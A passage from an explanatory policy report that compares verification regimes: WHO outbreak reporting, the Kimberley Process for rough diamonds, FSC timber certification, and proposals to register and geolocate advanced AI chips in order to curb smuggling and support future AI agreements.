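1. A government that learns of an unusual event asks four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unexpected? Could it spread across borders? Could it lead other countries to restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including SARS and smallpox, always require notification.
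2. The WHO may also use other sources, such as news reports, doctors and laboratories. It must then ask the government concerned to verify the information, and the government should send a first reply within 24 hours.
3. If the government refuses the WHO's offer to work with it, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows when the danger is great enough.
4. The head of the WHO can declare an international emergency on the advice of a committee of experts, and recommend measures that no country has to follow.

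Unofficial sources weaken a government's control over the news, which makes others more likely to detect a concealed outbreak. The regulations set no penalty for a government that stays silent. Under the fourth question, the prospect of travel bans is one of the grounds on which a government must report an outbreak, even though it is also the strongest reason to conceal one.

### What the WHO learned from Wuhan

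These rules faced a hard test at the end of 2019. According to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021), the WHO's office in China noticed a statement about "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission on 31 December. That day, WHO headquarters also found a media report about the same cases on ProMED, an online service where doctors and scientists share news of outbreaks. The WHO asked China for information the next day and got a reply on 3 January. The unofficial channel worked, at least at the start, because the WHO did not have to wait for a formal notification.

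It could not supply the most important facts, such as how easily the virus passed from person to person. The WHO did not say there was evidence of human transmission until 21 January. In Wuhan, the police had reprimanded an eye doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new illness. He died of it in February. News of an outbreak passes from doctors to hospital managers, city officials and the national government before it reaches the WHO, and anyone along the way may have a reason to stop it. Soviet whaling captains were in a similar position because their superiors wanted good figures.

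The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, requested by the WHO's member states, compared these events with each party's duties under the regulations, according to its 2021 summary. Its second report found that early signs in China could have been acted on more quickly and that "a largely hidden epidemic" helped the virus spread, The Journal (2021) reported. The Panel thought local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully, and it criticised the WHO's delays, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. The Panel could not compel anyone to provide records, so how much senior officials knew in the first weeks remains in dispute.

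The Panel's final report spread the blame more widely. It found that the WHO declared an emergency too late, on 30 January, and that governments elsewhere then wasted February, "a lost month" in which they could still have contained the virus (WUSF, 2021). The Panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. Those powers would make detection more likely, but they would not make a government act on an early alarm if it had decided to wait and see.

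### How other countries answered South Africa's report of Omicron

In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a heavily mutated variant of the Covid-19 virus. South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November, and its scientists announced it to the public the next day. Within hours Britain stopped flights from six southern African countries. The WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and the same day the United States announced a ban on most travellers from eight countries in the region.

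South Africa's foreign ministry complained, fairly, that the travel bans punished the country for its skill at sequencing viruses. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported the variant, but Washington imposed no similar ban on the Netherlands. The regulations let a country restrict travel beyond what the WHO advises only if no reasonable alternative would disrupt traffic less, and the WHO had asked governments to keep their borders open. Governments that ignored this request faced no penalty. The United States lifted its ban on 31 December, when Omicron was spreading widely at home.

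The governments that closed their borders had reason to, since they knew little about the variant and a few days' delay might have been worth having. But every health ministry could see that reporting the variant had led to the closures. A country that sequenced fewer samples, or waited two weeks to publish, would have kept its flights for longer and could have blamed someone else. Nobody has shown that a government later hid a variant for this reason, though evidence would be hard to find. Ethiopia's handling of cholera suggests that governments do learn to keep quiet, or at least to choose their words carefully.

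### What the amended regulations change

The WHO's members agreed on amendments to the regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. They create a higher level of alarm, a "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. They also set up a mechanism to find money for poorer countries' health systems and a committee of member states to promote compliance. The committee is expressly non-punitive and may only advise and assist.

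These measures are mostly facilitative and should help countries that fail to report because they have too few laboratories. They do much less about a government that has the laboratories but prefers not to report. In 2022 the United States proposed letting the WHO act on unofficial reports without first consulting the government concerned, but the final text kept the consultation. The amendments also do not compensate a country that loses trade after an honest report.

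The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, before they took effect, saying they threatened American sovereignty, although they give the WHO no power to order lockdowns or travel bans. It then left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. The United States had once wanted stronger powers against concealment, but it is now outside the new rules, and the WHO has lost one of the governments best able to check what others report.

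### How to make an honest report the cheaper choice

A variation on the earlier condition for cheating shows what a regime can change. Suppose that an honest report costs a government H, in lost trade or embarrassment. If it conceals the event, the truth still comes out with probability p. It then suffers H anyway, plus a penalty K for having hidden it. Reporting is cheaper when H is less than p × (H + K), which means that

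K > H × (1 − p) / p.

The invented figures below show how large the extra penalty must be.

| Chance that the truth comes out (p) | K needed if honesty costs 10 | K needed if honesty costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

If the added penalty for being caught (K) is zero, as it nearly was for the Soviet whalers, concealment is the better choice unless detection is certain. A regime can encourage honesty by raising the probability of detection (p), lowering the cost of telling the truth (H) or raising K, but each approach has difficulties.

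Independent observation raises p, and it works best when the observed state can neither refuse it nor supply the observer. The scientists who detected illegal CFC-11 in the air needed no permission from China. Genetic tests of whale meat sold in Japan and South Korea provide a similar check, and they have repeatedly found species that whalers could not legally have caught. But Norway and Japan both refused outside supervision of the DNA registers they set up for their legal catch, as Ivashchenko and Clapham note.

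Rules about visible equipment push p close to 1 by changing what a state has to be honest about. They work only when the forbidden activity requires something large and durable that private firms or port officials already have reason to look at. For disease, the nearest equivalent is the capacity to detect an outbreak. Outside experts can check whether a country has laboratories and trained staff, but a country with excellent laboratories may still withhold their results.

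Protecting those who report promptly lowers H. American aviation has done this for individuals since the 1970s. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid the penalty, and pilots and others have filed well over a million reports. Governments have no such arrangement among themselves, but they could promise a country that reports an outbreak within a set time that they will not close their borders to it without publishing their evidence. They could also compensate it for lost trade from a shared fund. The promise would be hard to keep, because a minister who leaves the airports open during a frightening outbreak answers to voters at home. The compensation would be more dependable than the promise, provided that governments paid into the fund beforehand. Anyone who reports an AI accident to a rival, as the new channel between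 Washington and Beijing allows, will have similar reasons to worry about the reaction.

Penalizing concealment more heavily than the event itself raises K. China's national government followed this logic in April 2003, when it dismissed officials after the true numbers came out. International bodies have rarely done anything comparable, because they need proof of what a government knew and when, and the government holds that evidence.

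Such penalties can also backfire when a state has already lied. Confessing then means a loss of H + K, so a larger K gives the state more reason to keep lying. The Soviet delegation was in this position for most of the 1960s, when admitting the illegal catch would have meant admitting years of false reports. Penalties for concealment therefore need a period in which a state can correct its record and lose little more than it would have lost by reporting on time. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for self-reports came close to this for Russia, which stayed under review but received money instead of a trade ban on its whole economy.

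## How the Kimberley Process certifies rough diamonds

Since 2003, the Kimberley Process has allowed a shipment of rough (uncut) diamonds to cross a border only if the exporting government certifies that the stones did not finance rebels. Tanker owners also had to show a certificate in port, which an inspector could check against the ship. Diamonds are much harder to check because they fit in a pocket and look much like stones from the country next door.

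### Wars, campaigners and a worried industry

In the 1990s rebels in Angola, Sierra Leone and other African countries sold diamonds to pay for their wars. Many of these stones were alluvial, meaning rivers had carried them away from the rock where they formed, and anyone with a shovel and a sieve could dig them up. According to the political scientist J. Andrew Grant, diamonds prolonged the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone but did not cause them.

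*Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024) describes how the scheme came about. Global Witness, a British campaign group, documented Angola's diamond trade in 1998, and a Canadian group did the same for Sierra Leone in 2000. The UN Security Council banned diamonds from Angola, and later from Sierra Leone, unless that country's government had certified them. Rebels evaded the bans by smuggling diamonds into neighbouring countries that did not require certificates of origin.

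Diamond companies, which sell a symbol of love, feared a consumer boycott like the one that had hurt the fur trade. Botswana, Namibia and South Africa, whose mines were in peaceful areas, feared losing revenue and called the first meeting in the South African town of Kimberley in May 2000. Governments fighting rebels also wanted to cut off their enemies' money. The problem was therefore fairly benign for nearly everyone in the talks, because the likely losers were the rebels, who were not included.

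### What the certificate certifies

The Kimberley Process's founding text, which is not a treaty, lists what participants "should" do, and each government writes the rules into its own law. About 80 countries had done so, according to IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015). The full text, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), sets out the following system.

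1. Each government sets up internal controls to keep conflict diamonds out of its exports, with penalties for offenders.
2. For each export, an official authority issues a numbered certificate that is hard to forge. It gives the weight and value of the stones, the exporter and the importer. The stones travel in a tamper-resistant container.
3. The importing authority checks the certificate and confirms receipt to the exporter's authority. In the EU, officials may open every container or select some by risk, and they detain shipments that fail.
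4. Participants do not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme.
5. Governments share statistics on production, imports and exports, so that others can spot a country that sells more than it mines.
6. Participants can send a review mission to a country suspected of serious breaches, but only with its consent.
7. An annual meeting of all participants, the plenary, takes decisions by consensus.

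The ban on trade with outsiders works like Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, since a producer that stays out loses the legal market. All of Africa's major diamond exporters joined at the start. Members can also face the ban. The scheme removed the Republic of Congo in 2004, after reviewers found that it was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, and readmitted it in 2007. Congo was a small exporter whose diamonds other members did not need, and few other members have been removed.

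The certificate describes a sealed package and does not identify individual stones. Officials in a capital city have to rely on dealers' paperwork to know which riverbed a diamond came from. If a parcel mixes stones from several countries, the certificate need not list those countries. When a trader re-exports diamonds from the EU, the authorities may accept a signed declaration from a member of an approved trade body as proof that the stones arrived legally. The scheme does not cover cut and polished stones.

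### How much of the peace came from the scheme

The Kimberley Process claims to cover 99.8 per cent of the world trade in rough diamonds, a figure repeated in The Indian Express' *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026). It also says that conflict diamonds have fallen from 15 per cent of the market in the 1990s to 1 per cent today, according to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025). The starting figure is doubtful, because the industry's own estimate at the time was about 4 per cent. Much of the fall would also have happened without any certificates, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme officially began. Angola's rebels gave up after the army killed their leader, and British and UN troops helped end the war in Sierra Leone.

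Binzel and colleagues tried to separate the scheme's effect from the general peace. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and used geology and river courses to identify 689 where alluvial diamonds were likely. They avoided mining records because fighting affects where people dig. They then compared battles in the diamond squares with battles in the rest from 1997 to 2013. Before the scheme, 8.6 per cent of diamond squares had a battle in a typical year. From 2002 to 2005 that share fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the other squares, and the reduction lasted.

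A comparison of squares within the same country and year, which accounts for events that affect a whole country equally, gave an estimated reduction of 4.5 points, still about half the original level. The result did not depend only on Angola and Sierra Leone. Squares suitable for gold, which diggers mine in much the same way but which the scheme does not cover, showed no such change.

This is better evidence than the scheme's own figures, though it leaves some doubt. If armies fight mainly over diamond fields, a peace deal will reduce battles most in those fields, and comparing squares within a country cannot remove that effect. The war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was winding down in the same years. The decline's start in 2002 is less of a problem than it seems, because governments that could issue certificates were supposed to start that spring.

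Earlier studies disagreed, but the main one that found no substantial effect examined industrial mines, where rebels rarely dig. *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2022) offers a plausible mechanism, finding that joint membership increased trade between countries while the scheme further reduced exports from countries at war. The certificates probably made it harder for rebels to sell diamonds, but they account for only part of the drop from 15 per cent to 1 per cent.

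### Marange and the departure of Global Witness

Thousands of diggers rushed to the Marange fields in eastern Zimbabwe after diamonds were found there in 2006. In late 2008 the army drove them out, firing on them from helicopters, and Human Rights Watch estimated that soldiers killed more than 200 people. Soldiers then forced villagers to dig diamonds for them.

None of this made the stones conflict diamonds under the scheme, which defines these as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict against legitimate governments. The soldiers worked for the government. Other participants could object only that Zimbabwe had lost control of its exports, since soldiers and smugglers were moving stones into Mozambique. They restricted exports from Marange on that ground in 2009. The negotiations that followed were about fences, guards and paperwork, which Zimbabwe could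 improve without answering for the killings. In November 2011 the participants allowed exports to resume.

Global Witness, which had helped found the scheme, left the following month. The decision on Marange was the deciding factor, according to a critique by the Belgian group Justice et Paix, *Does the Kimberley Process have a future?* Global Witness also complained that the scheme had failed to stop rebel diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and had tolerated years of rule-breaking by Venezuela. It concluded that shoppers still could not tell whether a diamond had funded violence, and that its own presence gave the certificate undeserved credibility. Other campaign groups stayed as observers without a vote to keep their access to meetings and review visits. Both choices were reasonable, but neither led the scheme to change its definition of conflict diamonds.

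### Stones that left the Central African Republic anyway

The definition did fit the Central African Republic, where a rebel coalition seized power in March 2013 and armed groups were funding themselves partly with diamonds. Participants suspended the country's exports that May. Diggers still needed an income, so they sold to smugglers, who took the stones to neighbouring countries where dealers could pass them off as local. By late 2014, a panel of UN experts estimated that about 140,000 carats had been smuggled out since the suspension. The old UN sanctions on Angola had failed in the same way. The neighbouring countries now issued certificates, but their officials could not tell where the diamonds had come from.

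Participants let some government-controlled areas of the Central African Republic resume exports from 2015. *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS, reports that progress stalled after 2019 as geopolitical tensions grew, particularly once mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group arrived. Wagner fought for the government, so, like the diamonds from Marange, those that paid for its operations fell outside the definition of conflict diamonds. The Kimberley Process readmitted the country in November 2024 (Kimberley Process, 2024).

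The campaign groups still in the Kimberley Process conclude in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, 2025) that an embargo without strong accompanying measures fuels smuggling and violence. The Montreal Protocol's members restricted Russia's exports but also gave it money to close its factories. Diggers in the Central African Republic faced export restrictions with little such help.

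### Russia and two missing words

Russia mines about a third of the world's diamonds, nearly all of them through Alrosa, a company in which the state owns a large share. These diamonds have helped pay for the war in Ukraine since the 2022 invasion, but they still travel with valid certificates because a government is waging the war. The EU wanted to discuss this at the November 2025 plenary in Dubai, and its diplomatic service (EEAS) complained afterwards in *Kimberley Process* (2025) that other participants had prevented it.

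Delegates in Dubai mainly discussed widening the definition of conflict diamonds. African producers proposed including violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and other non-state groups. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine insisted on adding "state actors". African governments and Russia refused, and the African governments said the words threatened their sovereignty. The chair counted 30 countries in favour of the African text, but a single objection was enough to block it.

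Western governments thus blocked a change that would have covered groups like Wagner. *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025), in the American jewellery trade magazine JCK, quotes one explanation from Hans Merket, an IPIS researcher and member of the Civil Society Coalition. He thought the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. The Coalition blamed no single side, because all sides had used vetoes. Participants also failed to agree on a closing statement or a chair for 2026. Israel had already blocked Qatar as chair, and the United States did not attend.

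India eventually took the chair and hosted the next plenary in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026. At the opening, the head of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, asked for "a decision on two words", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. Plenaries had already failed to agree on a definition of conflict diamonds in 2019, 2022 and 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026) lists four decisions from New Delhi, none of them about the definition. They covered the secretariat's funding and budget, continuity of leadership and the choice of Armenia as the next vice-chair. India had hoped for a communiqué agreed by all, but the meeting ended with a statement by the chair.

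Routine work continues despite the deadlock. Participants filed 54 annual reports for 2025 and finished six reports on review visits, according to Prokerala's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). But the Coalition said in Dubai that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review.

The G7 countries acted on Russian diamonds outside the Kimberley Process. They banned direct imports from January 2024 and that year extended the ban to larger Russian stones cut elsewhere. The extension mattered because customs rules had treated a Russian diamond polished in India as Indian. The EU also planned a tracing system that would register rough stones in Antwerp and follow them to the finished jewel. African producers objected to sending their diamonds through Belgium, dealers complained of delays, and the EU postponed compulsory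 tracing more than once. American importers mostly declare for themselves that their stones are not Russian. African producers accuse the West of bypassing the Kimberley Process. It did, but it had no way to act through the Process.

### How forest certifiers could act on Russia

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental groups and timber companies founded in 1993, certifies wood without relying on governments. Independent auditors inspect a forest against FSC standards and return every year. Each company that then owns the wood, from sawmill to printer, needs its own "chain of custody" certificate showing that it keeps certified wood separate or accounts for how much it mixes in. If one company in the chain has no certificate, the next cannot sell the product with the FSC label.

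In March 2022, within two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, the FSC announced that it would suspend all trading certificates in Russia and Belarus. It could do this because neither government had a veto. Russian companies lost the label but could still legally sell timber to buyers who did not care about it. Forest auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they inspect pay them. Greenpeace International left the FSC in 2018, partly because it thought the standards were too weak in badly governed regions.

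### Four properties of a workable tracing scheme

These schemes suggest four properties that decide whether tracing works.

1. A choke point. Tracing is easiest where all the goods pass through a few hands. Africa has a huge number of diamond diggers, but India cuts and polishes over 90 per cent of the world's diamonds, according to Asianet Newsable's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026). Checks in Indian workshops could catch stones that had slipped past African customs officers. But the country that hosts a choke point has to want to use it, and India's workshops need Russian supplies. Advanced AI chips pass through even fewer hands.

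2. A hard-to-forge identity for each item. The United Arab Emirates issued its first digital Kimberley certificate in late 2026, with a unique code that lets an importer check that the document is genuine, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تُطلق أول شهادة ذكية للماس الخام* (2026). A smuggled stone inside a properly certified parcel would still pass. Companies can scan a rough diamond and record its shape, but cutting destroys that shape, so someone has to record the stone again at the workshop.

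3. Auditors outside the control of the exporting state. Kimberley reviewers need an invitation, and officials who work for the exporting government issue the certificates. Auditors who are independent of the state may still depend on the company that pays them, as in forestry, so it matters who chooses them and who pays.

4. A rule that reaches governments. The Kimberley definition exempts the armies and police of its own members, and any member can veto a change. A scheme can avoid this by writing its rule about the goods, whoever profits from them, and by keeping the accused government out of the decision. Governments accept such terms more readily before they know which of them will be accused. By 2022 the Kimberley participants knew.

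## Tracing AI chips through the supply chain

Advanced AI chips come from a few factories and carry serial numbers, whereas rough diamonds come out of riverbeds in dozens of countries and carry none. Chips therefore already have two of the four properties that tracing needs, a choke point and an identity that is hard to forge. They still lack auditors whom the exporting state does not control and a rule that binds governments as well as smugglers. Any agreement to count chips or limit training compute would need all four.

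### Where the supply chain narrows

An AI chip starts as a pattern that a lithography machine prints on a silicon wafer. The factory cuts the wafer into chips, and a packaging plant joins each one to stacks of fast memory. Another company mounts the finished units in servers, usually eight or more in each, and a data centre runs the servers.

| Step | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
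| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines behind the most advanced chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most of the world's advanced chips; Samsung and Intel are far behind |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Three companies make nearly all of the fast memory sold outside China |
| Packaging | TSMC | Most of the work, with a few contractors adding capacity |
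| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Super Micro and others | Perhaps a dozen large companies |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and many smaller operators | A few very large owners and hundreds of others |

TSMC made over 90 per cent of advanced chips in 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips on the market. The best place to start recording chips is the packaging plant, where very few companies join each chip to its memory. By the time servers reach their buyers, the chips are spread among hundreds of owners. Most of the states that host the steps few companies carry out are American allies, and Washington has already persuaded several of them to restrict sales to China. Diamond tracing has less of this support, because India has no similar interest in keeping Russian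 diamonds out of its workshops.

### How a chip registry would work

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global chip registry as one of several tools for enforcing a pause in AI development. No such registry exists, but the parts it would need are fairly clear.

1. Each chip gets a unique identity. A printed serial number is easy to copy, so the chip also needs a secret key that the manufacturer builds in. NVIDIA already does this. Its newest chips sign a report on their own condition with a built-in certificate, and a company server checks the signature.
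2. The manufacturer records the first sale, including the buyer and the destination.
3. The seller and the buyer both report every later transfer, and the entry changes only if the two reports match. Owners also report chips that they scrap.
4. Inspectors choose entries at random and ask to see those chips.
5. A rule settles what happens when a chip is missing. The owner might have 30 days to produce the chip, its remains or proof of sale. After that the registry would treat the chip as diverted and could hold up the owner's next order.

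The fifth step matters most because inspectors cannot examine a missing chip. Unless the owner has to explain why it is missing, inspectors cannot win a dispute over it. ICAO's auditors likewise place the burden of proof on the state.

Memory suppliers' delivery records can be used to check how many chips a manufacturer reports. Suppose, hypothetically, that suppliers delivered 8 million memory stacks in a year and each chip uses eight. About a million chips should then exist, so if the registry lists only 900,000, someone has to account for the other 100,000 or so. The Kimberley Process compares diamond production and export figures for the same purpose, but its check is less precise because nobody knows exactly how many diamonds a riverbed yields.

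It is less clear who should run the checks. Avellar (2026) writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. She suggests that exporters or accredited private auditors could do some of the work, although no system for accrediting auditors exists yet. She adds that the same methods could later help monitor an international AI agreement. But China would not see an American agency, or an auditor it had accredited, as independent.

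### How many chips inspectors would have to see

Inspectors need to see surprisingly few chips. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips on a register are missing. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is present is 0.99, and the chance that *n* chosen chips are all present is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, inspectors need 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. That gives

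n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so they must check 299 chips. The answer barely depends on the size of the register, as long as it is large. For 10,000 chips it is 294, and for a million it is 299.

| Share missing | Missing from a register of 1 million | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 2,995 |

Allowing one per cent of chips to go missing is probably too generous for a large country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months, so 10,000 missing chips could be enough for a serious violation. To detect the loss of 1,000, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips, which is still manageable.

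The calculation assumes that inspectors pick the chips themselves and that each pick is independent. If whole eight-chip servers go missing together, checking every chip in 38 servers gives far less assurance than 299 independent picks, and inspectors would need to visit 299 servers to match it. One missing chip is weak evidence of cheating, since chips break and owners forget paperwork, so a registry would have to tolerate some losses. Sampling from the registry also misses any chip that was never registered.

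### Locating a chip by how fast it replies

Sending inspectors is expensive, and software can do part of their work. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with its built-in key, and the landmark measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be near the landmark.

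Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. A message to a chip has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. Suppose a buyer has declared that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore sends it a message. If the reply arrives 3 milliseconds later, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

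Suppose the reply takes 25 milliseconds. The chip could then be up to 2,500 kilometres away, a range that includes both Hainan and all of Malaysia. Internet traffic often takes detours or waits in queues, so a slow reply is not evidence that the chip has moved. It is only a reason for officials to try a closer landmark or send someone to look. The method is hard to fool as long as the key stays secret, because an owner can make a chip appear further away than it is but not nearer.

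Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory tracking, puts the figure at about 50 miles. Either would usually be enough to identify the right country, though not always near a border. Fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. A software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* from IAPS, which also published Avellar's report. That is a tiny fraction of the chips' value, but the estimate is for a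 basic system that might not withstand a determined government.

Avellar points out that chips in transit or in a warehouse are switched off and cannot reply to a timing check. She would use the check first, then send inspectors or ask for a video tour when something looks wrong. A government with the chips in its own laboratories could also try to extract their keys. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for a treaty need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, which is the standard nuclear inspectors work to.

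A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is computing. A chip that is where it should be may be predicting the weather or training a system that an agreement forbids. Cloud companies can often tell the difference from power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Meters inside the chip would work better. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take another four years for enough chips to have them.

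### How many controlled chips have reached China

Since 2022 the United States has barred the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Estimates of how many arrived anyway differ widely. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The two estimates may not count the same kinds of chip, and smuggling may have grown in 2025, but these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap. Nvidia says the diversion uncovered by officials and journalists is insignificant compared with the capacity China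 already has.

The known cases fall somewhere in between:

- In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in Texas over at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. A company and its owner had pleaded guilty.
- In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The press report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* put a March case against three people at $2.5 billion.
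- On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested a man accused of sending China servers worth more than $300 million, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, is under criminal investigation in the United States. Reuters reported that one of its executives had helped at least $7.5 billion of chips reach Chinese companies, El Español noted. Megaspeed says that it obeys export law.

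Only the first of these cases has led to guilty pleas. If all the allegations were true and a chip cost $30,000, the four cases would cover roughly 350,000 chips, about a sixth of Epoch's two million. Court cases cover only the diversion that investigators find, so the rest could easily exist, but Epoch's figure is not established.

AI models themselves can also provide evidence. Fernholz reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed models that Chinese companies had released for anyone to download and found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. Like measuring CFC-11 in the air, this method needs no help from the companies concerned. But it works only on published models, and the chips could have been located legally in another country.

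### What Congress and Nvidia have done

The main American bill on tracing is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The original Senate version gave exporters 180 days to fit chips with location checks and required them to report any diversion or tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. A House committee approved its own version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Lawmakers then attached it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the last senator whose consent they needed agreed to keep it there, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but they have passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

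The act would let companies choose between inspections, sworn statements and timing signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The choice matters because sworn statements are a form of self-reporting. CSET found in September that timing signals were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

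The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements untested and "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* objects more persuasively that any channel for reporting a chip's location gives hackers something new to attack. This risk is more a reason for careful design and outside testing than a reason to reject tracking, since operators already collect plenty of data from their chips. Alphabet reportedly tracks the location of its own AI chips to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

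Nvidia has since moved closer to the position of the bill's sponsors. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, optional software that data-centre operators can install to monitor their chips and that can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its replies. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing on export controls, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. It has not given a start date, and according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has not said what happens to a customer who refuses. Even with full cooperation, 100,000 chips would be a twentieth of the number that Epoch thinks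 were diverted.

### Why China objects

Chinese officials suspect that the United States could make a chip that reports its location do other things too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking. Nvidia has denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*.

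The Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Infobae reports that Foster wants to go further next year with a bill requiring every advanced chip to confirm its licence before it can connect. This would make enforcement much stronger, because smuggled chips would be useless. It would also confirm China's suspicion, since whoever issued the licences could disable the chips. A government that used such chips in its hospitals or power grid would let a rival disable them.

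China would have less reason to object to a registry that it ran jointly with the United States. Each country could host landmarks, inspect the software (Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring program) and draw its own samples. The United States would then have to list its own chips, including those in government data centres, which no American bill would require. The export rules bind foreign buyers and don't require Washington to tell Beijing how many chips it has. The Kimberley definition of conflict diamonds is similarly one-sided, since it covers diamonds that fund rebel groups but not those that fund governments.

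### Old chips, rented chips and Chinese chips

Unlike diamonds, chips remain identifiable in use and become outdated. A chip from 2022 is already several generations behind, so a register that began with new chips would cover most of the computing power that matters within some years. Until then, the existing stock is a serious gap. Fleet Intelligence can verify the identity of only the two newest generations. Prototypes of the timing check have worked on the older H100, but owners would have to agree to install it, and those with diverted chips would refuse.

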